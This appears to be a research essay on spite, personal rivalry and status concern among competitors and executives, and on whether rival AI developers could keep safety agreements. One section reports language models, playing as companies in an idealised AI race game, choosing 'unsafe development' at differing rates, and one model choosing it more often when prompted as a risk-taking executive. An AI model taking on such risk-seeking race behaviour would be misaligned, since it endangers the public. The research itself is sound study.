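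Groups can be nastier than individuals. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer and colleagues (2024) tested more than 10,000 people, including adolescents and nationally representative samples of adults. Jeon and Mago put the increase in destruction at roughly 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group, and attribute it to shared responsibility. Destruction fell when members had to justify their choices to each other. A board might therefore restrain a chief executive who refuses to cooperate if it discusses the refusal, but could make things worse if it approves the refusal without discussion.

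Two studies, one by El Harbi and colleagues and one by Saadaoui, found that people with stronger entrepreneurial traits were more likely to destroy others' money. This is only weak evidence about company founders, because the wider results on personality are mixed.

### How common is spite overall?

Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. When people could reduce someone else's income with no prospect of financial gain, they did so at 29% of opportunities and destroyed about 20% of the maximum they could have.

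How often people paid to harm others varied widely by type of game. The rate was 60% in *vendetta games*, where two players take turns and can steal from each other at an overall loss, and 14% in cooperation games where players could punish each other and retaliate. An appendix, *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, gives rates of 33% for joy-of-destruction games and 22% for money burning.

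Published studies found slightly less destruction than unpublished ones, so publication bias does not seem to have exaggerated the problem. Field and online experiments found more destruction than laboratory ones, so the behaviour is unlikely to be peculiar to students in a laboratory. Fair procedures reduced destruction. Being seen by other people also reduced it, though the evidence for this was weaker. Being seen only by the victim made no clear difference.

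These figures still overstate spite in one respect. In the simplest games, destruction is the only activity available, and some participants may destroy out of boredom. Jeon and Mago report that Müller and colleagues found much less destruction when they gave people another activity, and almost none when they described the money as the group's common property.

Psychologists use a different test, which gives a lower figure. *Social value orientation* is a person's general preference about how to divide things between themselves and somebody else. In a typical question, people choose between

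- 480 points for themselves and 80 for the other person
- 540 for themselves and 280 for the other
- 480 each.

The first choice is the competitive one. Compared with the second, it gives the chooser 60 fewer points and the other person 200 fewer, so only someone with a σ above 0.3 should prefer it. People who consistently choose this way count as competitors. Au and Kwong (2004), in *Measurements and Effects of Social-Value Orientation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 47 studies and found that about 12% of people were competitors, 38% were individualists, who maximise their own points, and 46% were cooperators.

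A σ of 0.3 would ruin some of the agreements in the stag hunts above. If leaders were like the general population and each had an independent 12% chance of being a competitor, a group of five would include at least one about 47% of the time. But leaders are not a random sample, and a preference about points may not carry over to decisions worth billions.

There is little evidence on how the size of the stakes affects destruction. Masclet and Rebière, as described by Jeon and Mago, found that people destroyed only slightly less when the money was real than when it was imaginary, but the real sums were small. At the highest price in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, people spent about 15% of their earnings on destroying other people's money. It would be surprising if many chief executives spent 15% of their company on harming a rival.

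Using strangers creates a bias in the other direction, because anonymous players have no shared history and therefore no personal rivalry. Even a little information about the other player can matter. Chowdhury and colleagues found that Americans destroyed more when they learned the other player's political affiliation, but Simunovic and colleagues found no such effect for groups they had invented for the experiment.

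### Contests for a prize

In a race, hurting a rival can also help a developer win. The closest laboratory equivalent is a *contest*, in which players spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize and nobody gets their money back. In the simplest version, one player spends *x*, the other spends *y*, and the first wins with probability x/(x + y).

If the prize is worth *V*, two selfish players each spend V/4 in equilibrium. With a spite weight of σ, each spends

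(1 + σ)V/4

because losing now also means watching the rival collect the prize. For a prize of 100, each spends 25 at σ = 0 and 37.50 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1 each spends 50, and together they use up the whole value of the prize.

Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments and found that players spent a median of 72% more than the selfish equilibrium. For spite alone to explain this in a two-player contest, σ would have to be 0.72, much higher than most people's choices in the money-burning experiments require. But a selfish player who gets pleasure worth 72 from winning a prize of 100 would spend the same amount, so the size of the overspend can't distinguish spite from joy of winning.

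In *Experimental Comparison of Multi-Stage and One-Stage Contests* (2010), Sheremeta offered people a prize of zero, and about 40% still spent money trying to win. Spite over a rival's winnings doesn't explain this, since the rival would have gained nothing by winning. These people either enjoyed winning, wanted the status or made a mistake.

In *The Appearance of Homo Rivalis* (2008), Herrmann and Orzen measured participants' social preferences separately and found that spite, rather than a dislike of inequality, drove spending in their contests. In *Impulsive Behavior in Competition* (2018), Sheremeta compared several explanations and found that impulsiveness was the most important. Spite is therefore likely to be only one of several causes of the 72% overspending.

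Auctions have the same problem. Karakostas and colleagues left second-price auctions out of their analysis because they could not separate spiteful bids from confused ones, and they think confusion is often the better explanation. But their figures include contests in which players could sabotage each other, where the sabotage rate was 48% according to the appendix. Some of this sabotage was self-interested, because it can help a player win.

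The cause of the excess matters somewhat for a safety agreement. A leader who enjoys winning might accept a competition over something harmless, such as a benchmark or a scientific prize, but a spiteful leader would still object to the rival doing well.

### An AI race with human players

The experiment by Domingos and Han mentioned earlier, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, is a contest that looks much more like a race between developers. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, set out its rules in full:

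- In each round, both players secretly choose safe development, which moves them forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5.
- A round pays 1 each if both are safe and 2 each if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the safe one gets 0.6.
- After the fifth round and every later one, there is a 20% chance that the race ends. It lasts nine rounds on average.
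- Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100. If they are level, they split it.
- The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the round payments. The chance of this is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe. In a tie, both players face this risk. A player who finishes behind does not.

The table shows what a player can expect from a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, at each of the experiment's three maximum risks. The figures are new calculations based on the experiment's rules.

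| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Even at the highest risk, being unsafe once is very profitable. It puts the player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it. The safe rival's total falls from 59 to 8.6. A rival who notices will want to catch up, and if each keeps responding to the other, both could end up taking far more risk than either wanted.

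The design does not isolate spite, because even a player who didn't care about the rival would have good reason to make an unsafe choice. That choice takes 0.4 from the rival in that round, but it also adds 1.4 to the player's own earnings and brings the prize closer. To detect spite, experimenters could let players pay to set a rival back once they could no longer win the prize themselves.

The 341 participants made unsafe choices about 56% of the time over the first five rounds. An evolutionary model of the game predicted unsafe play 99% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 98% when it was 60%, and 2% when it was 90%. The participants' unsafe play showed no comparable drop between the 60% and 90% risk levels.

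Participants responded more to falling behind and to their opponent, whose unsafe moves they tended to copy. In a statistical model of their choices, the opponent's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight. Copying an unsafe move could be retaliation, fear of losing or a sensible attempt to keep up, and the data don't show which. Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses, not in the test they had planned, so the patterns need replication.

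About half of the participants fell into a group that started aggressively and tended to respond in kind, and 39% into one that started cautiously. Pham and colleagues describe their grouping as noisy. But if people differ this much in how they start a race, a cautious developer has a fair chance of meeting an aggressive one, and the tendency to copy could then make both aggressive.

### The same race with language models

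Pham and colleagues also gave the game to language models, which played as the companies. For seven of these models, they compared 60 sequences of play each with the human data:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but its sequences of choices differed from people's. Pham and colleagues identified 11 common patterns in the sequences, and people's choices included all 11. Over half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them. All of Claude Opus 5's sequences and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fitted two patterns, each of which began with both sides playing safe.

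The models also responded to different things. Claude Sonnet 5 responded most to the opponent's last move, as people did, while GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap between the players and two of the Gemini models to the level of risk. A race between companies advised by different models might therefore go quite differently from one in which they all used the same model.

Some models may not understand the game well. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. Newer and larger models may do much better. When a small model makes an unsafe choice, it may just be reacting to the wording, so there is little basis for calling the choice spiteful or strategic.

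Races with three to five companies calculate round payments differently. All the companies share a benefit of 4, with each unsafe company getting one and a half times as much as each safe one, and each safe company then pays a cost of 1. If all are safe, each earns 1 per round in a race of two but loses 0.2 per round in a race of five. If all five are unsafe, each earns 0.8. Safety is therefore harder to afford in larger races, at least until someone wins the prize.

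However, the models' unsafe behavior did not increase steadily as more companies joined. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which resembles how people behave when they fear falling behind. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

Instructions about character had a much larger effect than position in the race. While leading, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 6% of the time when the prompt described the company's executive as very cautious about risk, and 63% of the time when it described the executive as very willing to take risks. With the risk-taking executive, the model made unsafe choices more often in the lead than in last place.

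## Do personal rivalries change what competitors and chief executives do?

The heads of competing companies usually know each other, unlike the strangers in most money-burning experiments. People lie more and take bigger risks against a personal rival than against other opponents, and some of the studies that found this used random assignment. There is much less evidence on chief executives, and it rarely separates hostility towards one competitor from a general wish to rank first.

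### What makes two competitors rivals

For a 2010 study of college basketball, Kilduff and colleagues asked student sportswriters to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly their university's team regarded each of the other teams in its league as a rival. The final sample had 362 writers at 71 universities. About 50% of the variation in ratings came from which two teams were paired. Another 26% came from some teams attracting more rivalry than others, and only 5% from some teams feeling more rivalry toward opponents in general. Oregon State's writers, for example, gave the University of Oregon a 10, although their average rating for all opponents was 5.5.

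If chief executives are similar, knowing that someone is combative in general won't help much in predicting how they will treat a given competitor.

Location was the best predictor of rivalry. Rivalry was about 2.4 points stronger between teams in the same state, after allowing for distance. It was also stronger between teams that had played each other more often and whose past games were more evenly split. All-time records predicted rivalry better than records from the last three seasons. These are correlations, and some may reflect real stakes, since neighbouring teams compete for the same fans and recruits. But current stakes don't easily explain why close results from decades ago would still matter.

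Most of the rivalries were mutual. When they weren't, weaker teams tended to feel more rivalry towards stronger teams than the stronger teams felt towards them, so a leading company might underestimate how much its competitors resent it.

Rivalry can also form quickly. *When Rivalry Backfires* (Grad, Riedl and Kilduff, 2025) reports that experiments have produced mild to moderate rivalry after just a few interactions, even online. Rivalry may also outlast the conditions that created it. Kilduff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had been assigned to compete kept competing after the rules changed to make cooperation the better choice. Developers that release similar systems and keep overtaking each other might also keep competing for a while, even if a new regulation or subsidy made caution profitable.

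### Rivals make each other try harder

In *Driven to Win* (2014), Kilduff studied amateur runners and identified likely rivals from their age and gender, how often they had raced each other and how close the results were. The analysis covered 82 runners in 112 races, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Upside of Rivalry*. Runners were about 4.9 seconds per kilometre faster, or 25 seconds over 5 km, when at least one rival was in the race.

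This result is correlational, because runners choose their races. A runner might enter the same fast events as their rivals, or race only when fit. The psychologist Thomas Britt cautions in Science News' *To do your best, find a rival* that the link doesn't quite prove that rivals cause the extra speed. But Kilduff notes in Runner's World that rivals finished an average of 9 seconds per kilometre apart, so they were not simply running side by side.

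Grad and colleagues have stronger causal evidence, from almost 20 years of timed programming contests on the website Topcoder. The site randomly assigns contestants to virtual rooms of about 18 people, so chance determines how many old rivals each contestant faces. The researchers scored the rivalry between each pair by how often they had met in the past year, how often they had finished within a few points of each other and how long they had been neighbours on the leaderboard.

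An increase of one standard deviation in rivalry raised a programmer's score by 4.3 points, or about 2% of the average score. More skilled programmers benefited, while those one standard deviation below average in skill did slightly worse against rivals. Rivalry also hurt programmers who were close to dropping into a lower status category. For someone of average skill in this position, the same increase lowered the score by about 4.6 points.

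Rivalry could speed up a race between developers by making talented engineers work harder, even if nobody cuts precautions to win. A rival's success may have a similar effect. Columbia Business School describes a study of professional and college sports in which teams tended to do better in the playoffs when their rival had done well the year before. This is a correlation, and it was strongest when the rival had won the championship.

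### Lying to rivals and gambling against them

*Whatever It Takes to Win* (2016), by Kilduff and colleagues, is about dishonesty and foul play. *Going for It on Fourth Down* (2018), by To, Kilduff and colleagues, tests whether rivalry also makes people take bigger risks. The first four results in the table come from the 2016 paper and the last two from the 2018 paper.

| Outcome | Against a rival | Against another opponent | Random assignment? |
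|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow cards per football match | 6.0 | 4.3 | No |
| Students who lied for money | 50% | 12% | Yes |
| Sellers who misled a buyer | 56% | 33% | Yes |
| Sellers who misled someone they knew | 47% | 25% | Yes |
| Two-point attempts in American football | 6.7% | 4.9% | No |
| Cards turned over per round | 20.2 | 17.3 | Yes |

Kilduff and colleagues studied 2,788 matches in Italy's top football league and found that referees gave more yellow cards for foul play when the two teams were rivals, meaning they came from the same city. The difference remained after they allowed for the teams' league positions, the size of the crowd and how strict the referee usually was. But referees may also expect trouble in these matches and punish players sooner.

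In the first experiment, students at Ohio State University advised an unseen partner which of two options to choose. One option paid the student 80 cents and the partner 40 cents, and the other did the reverse. Only the student knew which was which. Some students believed their partner was from the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great rival, while others believed their partner was from Berkeley or Virginia. The partner's supposed university had a large effect on lying, but only 65 students were in the final analysis, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

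Disliking the other university did not explain the lies, and spite isn't needed to explain them. Students were told that about 80% of partners follow the advice, so they could expect a lie to gain them 24 cents on average and cost the partner the same amount. Someone with no scruples and a spite weight (σ) of zero would therefore lie to everybody. The experiment shows that people have fewer scruples about lying to rivals, but not that they would pay to hurt them.

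In the next two experiments, participants played the owner of a car dealership selling equipment to a competitor. They already had an offer of $25,000 and had to decide what to tell the buyer about it. In one experiment, the instructions described the buyer as either an evenly matched competitor of 20 years or a newcomer with no shared history. In the other, participants imagined negotiating with someone from their own lives. When this was an acquaintance they had never competed with, 19% were deceptive, not much less than the 25% for an ordinary competitor.

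Most of the extra deception was indirect, such as calling the $25,000 "a very strong offer". In the first version, false figures were about as common against newcomers (24%) as against rivals (28%). If negotiators from hostile AI companies behave the same way, they may be more likely to exaggerate their safety work in vague terms than to falsify test results. An agreement that requires specific figures would leave them less room to exaggerate.

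Sellers' answers to other questions suggest a possible cause. They said that their self-worth and status depended more on how they did against a rival, and those who said so also cared more about winning than about how they won. In a blog post on the research, Kilduff and co-authors suggest that even without direct competition, reading a news article about a rival company could be enough to put someone in this frame of mind.

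To and colleagues' football data cover nine seasons of the NFL, the main American league. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one point, which succeeds 99% of the time, or try for two, which succeeds 46% of the time. The average gain is similar, but trying for two is riskier. Teams did so 37% more often against rivals. They were also 7% more likely to gamble on a fourth down, when failure hands the ball to the opponent in a better position. Both patterns are statistically significant only when the analysis allows for differences between teams and seasons, so this evidence is not very robust.

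The experiment is more convincing. To and colleagues recruited University of Arizona students who felt a strong rivalry with Arizona State. Each student played a card game against an actor wearing a hat from either Arizona State or the University of Colorado. Players turned over cards from a set of 32, earning 10 points for each of the 30 good cards. If they turned over either of the two bad cards, they lost all their points from that round.

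With an honestly shuffled deck, stopping after 10 or 11 cards gives the highest average score, about 47 points a round. Students typically stopped after 17 cards against Colorado, which would earn an average of about 36 points, and after 20 against their rival, Arizona State, which would earn about 27. These averages are new calculations. In most rounds of the experiment, the experimenters rigged the deck so that the bad cards came late, to see how far people would go. Both groups took too much risk, and the rivalry made this worse. The students' hearts also beat faster against the rival.

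Competition alone may not change how much risk people take. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson gave a version of the same task to 115 people and found that those who were competing took no more or less risk on average than those who were not. Who the opponent is may therefore matter more than whether there is one, though no single experiment has compared people facing a rival, people facing another opponent and people not competing.

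Players in the card game gambled to get ahead, as developers in a race might, but a bad card hurt only the player who turned it over. A developer's failed gamble might also harm its rival and everyone else, and none of these experiments shows whether rivalry makes people more willing to take risks that could harm others.

### Refusing joint gains near the top of a ranking

People can also turn down a good deal because of the other party's rank, even with no shared history. In *Ranks and Rivals* (2006), Stephen Garcia, Avishalom Tor and Richard Gonzalez asked people to make hypothetical choices as competitors at various ranks. Those in second or third place were less willing to maximise joint gains with the competitor ranked next to them than those in 202nd or 203rd place. Participants were also more competitive near the bottom of a ranking or near an important cut-off in the middle. *Psychology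 of Competition* (Garcia et al., 2013) gives a broader account in which both personality and situation make people compare themselves with others, and comparison makes them competitive.

To see what such a refusal implies, suppose the second-placed company is worth 100 and the third-placed one 95. A joint project would add 10 to the second-placed company and 25 to its rival, and without it each would gain 5. A selfish leader of the second-placed company accepts, because 10 is more than 5. Refusing leaves the company 5 worse off and the rival 20 worse off, so a leader with σ above 0.25 refuses. A leader who cares only about rank also refuses, because the project would put the rival ahead by 120 to 110.

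The same numbers could apply to companies in 202nd and 203rd place, so neither a fixed σ nor an equal concern for every place in the ranking can explain why people near the top are less cooperative. People seem to value a place more when it is close to first. This is a problem for safety agreements, because the participation of developers near the top matters most. Terms that leave the order unchanged, such as an equal delay for everyone, might help.

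These choices were hypothetical, but people also spend real money on rank. For *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (2014), Gary Charness, David Masclet and Marie Claire Villeval paid participants a flat wage, so a higher rank earned them no extra money. Telling people how they ranked made them work harder on average. But some also paid to sabotage others' work or inflate their own results, and the opportunity for sabotage badly damaged performance. Sabotage among peers fell when the experimenters gave participants a shared group identity.

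Rank had no financial value, so ordinary self-interest does not explain the sabotage. Participants were assigned at random, so it also cannot be explained by unusually nasty people choosing the ranked version. The remaining explanations are concern for status and spite, which the experiment does not separate.

### When another chief executive wins an award

Wei Shi, Yan Zhang and Robert Hoskisson looked for status concern among real executives in *Ripple Effects of CEO Awards* (2017) by studying competing firms after a chief executive won an award from the business press. The competitors' chief executives made more acquisitions after the award than before. The increase was larger for those who had come closer to winning themselves, and investors reacted less favourably to acquisitions made after the award than to earlier ones.

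Magazines do not choose award winners at random, so something other than the award may explain why competitors buy other firms. A winner's industry may already be booming, and firms in booming industries buy other firms. Comparing the same competitors before and after the award helps account for permanent differences between them, but not for a boom that happens at the same time.

Ordinary competition could also explain some of the increase. An award might help the winner attract customers and staff, and competitors may need to grow to keep up. The poor investor reaction is evidence against this explanation, but it isn't decisive, because a sensible defensive acquisition can still be bad news for investors. The best evidence that status matters is the larger effect among executives who nearly won, because they had the most reason to feel that the award should have been theirs.

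None of this shows hostility towards the winner. An executive who buys a third company to look more impressive does the winner no particular harm, and might have done the same whoever had won.

### Envy and merger waves

*Do Envious CEOs Cause Merger Waves?* (Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor, 2010) offers a theory of why mergers come in bursts. Chief executives of larger firms earn more. When one of them makes an acquisition for a good business reason and gets a raise, others become envious and look for acquisitions too, even if these are bad for shareholders.

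Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which subtracts α times the amount by which a person is behind from their own payoff, shows how envy could lead a chief executive to accept a merger that loses them money. Suppose the merger would raise the executive's pay by $300,000 but reduce the value of their shares by $500,000. An executive who cared only about their own money would refuse, since the merger would cost them $200,000 overall. But one who also envied a better-paid counterpart would value narrowing the pay gap by $300,000, and would accept the merger if their α were above two thirds.

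Goel and Thakor theorize that envy among chief executives can cause merger waves. Their theory predicts that, compared with later acquisitions in a wave, earlier ones will earn better returns for the buyer, involve smaller targets and bring larger pay rises for the buyer's top managers. Their data on mergers fit all three predictions, but they infer envy from these patterns and do not measure it.

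Selection could produce some of the same patterns, because the firms with the best opportunities probably buy first and leave worse targets for the rest. Ordinary competition could too, if later buyers have to pay more or fear being left too small to survive. The prediction about pay is harder to explain in these ways, though managers who make better deals may earn bigger raises.

Even if envy does drive merger waves, it differs from spite because the envious executive in the theory closes the gap by getting more, not by making someone else get less. This difference matters for safety agreements. An agreement that slowed the leader might appeal to an envious executive who was behind, even if it also did some harm to their own firm.

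### What it cost to win Guidant

The fight over Guidant, an American maker of heart devices, is a well-known example of a costly corporate rivalry. Johnson & Johnson agreed to buy the company for $25.4 billion in December 2004. Guidant then had to recall some of its implantable defibrillators, and in November 2005 Johnson & Johnson negotiated the price down to $21.5 billion.

Boston Scientific, which had a long-running feud with Johnson & Johnson over stents (small tubes that hold arteries open), offered about $25 billion the following month. In January 2006 Johnson & Johnson raised its bid twice, to about $24.2 billion, or $71 a share. Boston Scientific then offered $80 a share, or about $27 billion, and Johnson & Johnson dropped out.

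Boston Scientific paid nearly $3 billion more for Guidant than Johnson & Johnson had last offered. It also covered the $705 million fee that Guidant owed Johnson & Johnson for breaking their agreement, and in 2015 it paid Johnson & Johnson another $600 million to settle a lawsuit over the takeover. Johnson & Johnson received $1.3 billion from these two payments, so if Boston Scientific wanted to hurt its rival, the takeover was a poor way to do it. Boston Scientific later wrote off billions of dollars of the purchase price.

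Kilduff and colleagues say in their 2010 paper that Boston Scientific overpaid for a company largely because it was bidding against a rival, and they quote a journalist who called the deal "arguably the second-worst" acquisition ever. They also cite evidence that bidders in auctions are more likely to exceed their own limits when they face a few competitors than when they face many.

The price alone can't show whether Boston Scientific acted out of spite. Suppose Guidant was worth $25 billion to Boston Scientific, and Johnson & Johnson would have gained $4 billion by buying it. Paying $27 billion then means giving up $2 billion to deny the rival $4 billion, which requires a σ of at least 0.5. But if owning Guidant would have let Johnson & Johnson take $2 billion in profits from Boston Scientific's other products, paying $27 billion makes sense without any spite. Nobody outside the two companies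 knows which figures are closer to the truth.

A simpler explanation is also possible. When bidders are unsure what a company is worth, the one that overestimates its value the most tends to win, whatever it thinks of the others. The case is also subject to selection bias, because people remember it for having gone so badly. Johnson & Johnson was in the same rivalry but stopped bidding. To learn how often rivalry leads to overpayment, researchers would also have to count the contested takeovers in which rivals bid sensibly or walked away.

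British Airways' treatment of Virgin Atlantic is a clearer example of hostile conduct. Kilduff and colleagues report that British Airways staff called Virgin's customers to tell them that their flights had been cancelled, and spread a rumour that Virgin's head, Richard Branson, had HIV. Virgin won a libel case against British Airways in 1993. Even this conduct could have been profitable for British Airways if nobody had found out.

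Rival companies that compete in many markets at once sometimes hold back from attacking each other, because an attack in one market invites retaliation in the others. Kilduff and colleagues think the hostility persists and may come out elsewhere. Such restraint might be enough for a safety agreement, as long as the threat of retaliation remains.

### What nobody has measured

In these studies of executives, researchers infer envy or rivalry from acquisitions, prices and near misses, all of which could have other causes. None of the studies directly measures what a chief executive feels about a named rival. The studies that do measure feelings used students, online workers and athletes.

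Researchers may be able to fill this gap. In the basketball study, Kilduff and colleagues compared the sportswriters' ratings with those of 134 players and 23 coaches and found a correlation of 0.89. Journalists who cover an industry might judge its rivalries about as well as sportswriters do. For work on companies, the 2016 paper suggests surveying industry experts or analysing the text of media reports, while controlling for how much the firms' markets overlap. That control is essential for AI companies, because the firms with the most heated relationships are likely to compete for the same customers.

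Also, no one seems to have tested whether such feelings block agreements that would benefit both sides. In 2010 Kilduff and colleagues suggested that others study whether people give up their own gains to limit a rival's, and whether they refuse to cooperate with a rival when cooperating would benefit them. The later experiments on dishonesty don't answer the question about agreements. In the car dealership study, for instance, participants wrote only an opening message, so we don't know whether rivals would have failed to agree on a price.

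A suitable experiment would offer managers the same agreement, with the same payoffs and penalties for cheating, and vary only whether the other party was a personal rival, an ordinary competitor or a stranger. If managers turned down rivals more often, a follow-up could make cheating impossible. If they still refused, that would suggest spite or concern about status, but if they stopped refusing, that would suggest they had mainly distrusted their rivals.

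Personal rivalry might even make people more willing to cooperate. According to Medical Xpress' *Harnessing a personal rivalry* (2014), Kilduff and a doctoral student, Jeff Thomas, were studying whether rivals sometimes cooperate more readily than other competitors because they share a sense of identity. Two people who have spent years on the same problem may understand each other better than anyone else does, and each may take the other's warnings more seriously than a regulator's.

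## How have rival firms and scientists cooperated, or failed to, in other fields?

AI companies have worked together on safety for only a few years, but some other industries have a longer record. Their experience suggests that rivals who distrust each other can keep an agreement for years if cheating is likely to be discovered. Shared concern about safety seems to achieve much less without outside checks. But none of the cases below clearly involves a leader who would accept a loss to hurt a rival, so they are better evidence about distrust than about spite.

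| Case | How hostile were the parties? | What could they lose? | Who could check? | Who could punish? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear utilities, from 1979 | Little direct competition | Public support for every plant | An industry institute and the regulator | The regulator | Safety improved greatly |
| US chemical firms, from 1989 | Ordinary competitors | The industry's reputation | Each firm assessed itself | The trade association, which expelled nobody | Members cut pollution no faster than other firms |
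| Human genome projects, 2000 | Public feud | Scientific credit and, for one side, income | Anyone could see the announcement | Nobody | Joint announcement, separate papers |
| US sugar refiners, 1928–36 | Distrust and secret price cuts | Profits | Trade association, brokers and customers | The trade association, weakly | Profit margins rose until the courts intervened |
| Sydney hotel managers | Some were friends | Room revenue | Other friends | The group, informally | Hotels with friendlier managers earned more |

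### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US nuclear utilities responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which assesses safety at its members' plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes this as a surprisingly successful case of an industry regulating itself. After more than a hundred interviews, Rees concluded that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and that INPO did a lot to change them.

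The utilities were "hostages" because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Shared damage can counteract spite. Suppose an accident would cost a rival $1 billion and a leader's own company $200 million. The leader would welcome the accident if their spite weight (σ) were above 0.2. If their own company would lose $800 million, they would welcome it only if σ were above 0.8. Even a fairly hostile leader might then help a rival run its plant safely.

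INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO twice chose to show its own assessments to the commission, which could then inspect for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. Disclosure was rare, but members knew that INPO could do it again.

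This was a fairly easy case for cooperation, though. King and Lenox point out that few companies were involved and that government regulation limited competition between them. A utility was therefore unlikely to lose customers by teaching another how to avoid accidents.

INPO may not deserve most of the credit for the nuclear industry's safety culture. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces that culture to protesters who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants, and to stricter regulation and enforcement after the accident. Utilities faced INPO, the regulator and the protesters at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

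### Chemical firms without penalties

Chemical companies also suffered for each other's accidents. In the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls suggested that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

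The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for cutting pollution. King and Lenox note that a firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but never did, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors can punish each other.

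King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for a facility of the same size in the same line of business.

Firms that joined tended to pollute more than similar firms that didn't, and they then improved more slowly. After the programme began, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the period, so the programme might well have looked like a success without a comparison group.

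The evidence that members did worse is inconclusive. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. It is fairly clear that the programme did not make members improve faster than other firms, but much less clear that it slowed them down.

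Self-interest can explain this failure without spite. Suppose a clean-up costs a firm $10 million and improves the industry's reputation, a benefit worth $30 million that firms share in proportion to their size. A firm with 5% of the industry gains $1.5 million, so it leaves the work to others. A firm with 40% gains $12 million and would do the work even if nobody else did. King and Lenox use similar reasoning to explain why a large company such as Du Pont would join.

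Dirty firms had different reasons to join. Membership could be a "smoke screen" that made it harder for outsiders to tell good firms from bad ones, and after an accident a member could cite the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

The contrast with nuclear power suggests that outside checks and penalties matter, but the two industries also differed in their number of firms, how fiercely those firms competed, and what they were protecting. King and Lenox argue that pollution hurt chemical firms mainly by damaging their reputations, which a trade association can improve by changing public opinion without reducing pollution.

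### The race to sequence the human genome

The genome race was much more personal. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international consortium formed in 1990, faced little competition in reading human DNA until 1998, when Craig Venter predicted that his new company, Celera Genomics, would finish sooner. The two sides tried to collaborate early in 2000, but according to Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome rivals make up*, the attempt failed because they disagreed about publishing and sharing data.

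Ari Patrinos, who ran biological research at the US Department of Energy, then invited Venter and Francis Collins, the head of the public project, to his house for pizza. The three met alone, and Patrinos later said that the tension eased quickly. He was hardly neutral, since the idea for the public project had come from his department, but Venter evidently trusted him. In a 2013 interview released by NHGRI (2019), the US government's genome institute, Patrinos mentioned that he still did a little work for Venter. A go-between apparently doesn't have to be independent if both sides are willing to talk to them.

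On 26 June 2000 all three men took part in a White House (2000) press briefing on the completion of the first survey of the human genome. Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* called the arrangement behind the announcement an "uneasy truce". The arrangement gave both sides credit, but Bioprocess Online's *Human genome sequence declared finished at White House ceremony* (2000) reported the next day that publication was still unsettled. In February 2001 the public project published its results in *Nature* and Celera published its own in *Science*.

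Even two leaders who care only about who gets the credit can both gain from sharing it if feuding hurts them both. Suppose sole credit is worth 1, shared credit is worth 0.5, and continuing the feud leaves each side 0.1 worse off through lost reputation and distraction. A side with a 55% chance of winning sole credit expects 0.45 from fighting on, which is less than it would get from sharing. Both sides prefer to share as long as each has less than a 60% chance of winning. Shortly before the announcement, Collins told reporters that both sides were tired of talk about a race, so the feud was probably hurting them.

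Celera may have thought its chances were better than 60%. Bioprocess Online reported that everyone agreed the public project was months or years behind. But Celera had used the public project's data, and would have had trouble claiming all the credit.

The agreement to make a joint announcement was easy to keep because the event took only a morning and everyone could see whether both sides attended. Sharing data would have required good faith for much longer, and it threatened Celera's plan to sell access to its data. That conflict could have prevented a larger deal even if Collins and Venter had liked each other. Patrinos's mediation is good evidence that a mediator can help hostile rivals share credit, but not that one can get them to keep a promise that would cost them money.

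### Sugar refiners who didn't trust each other

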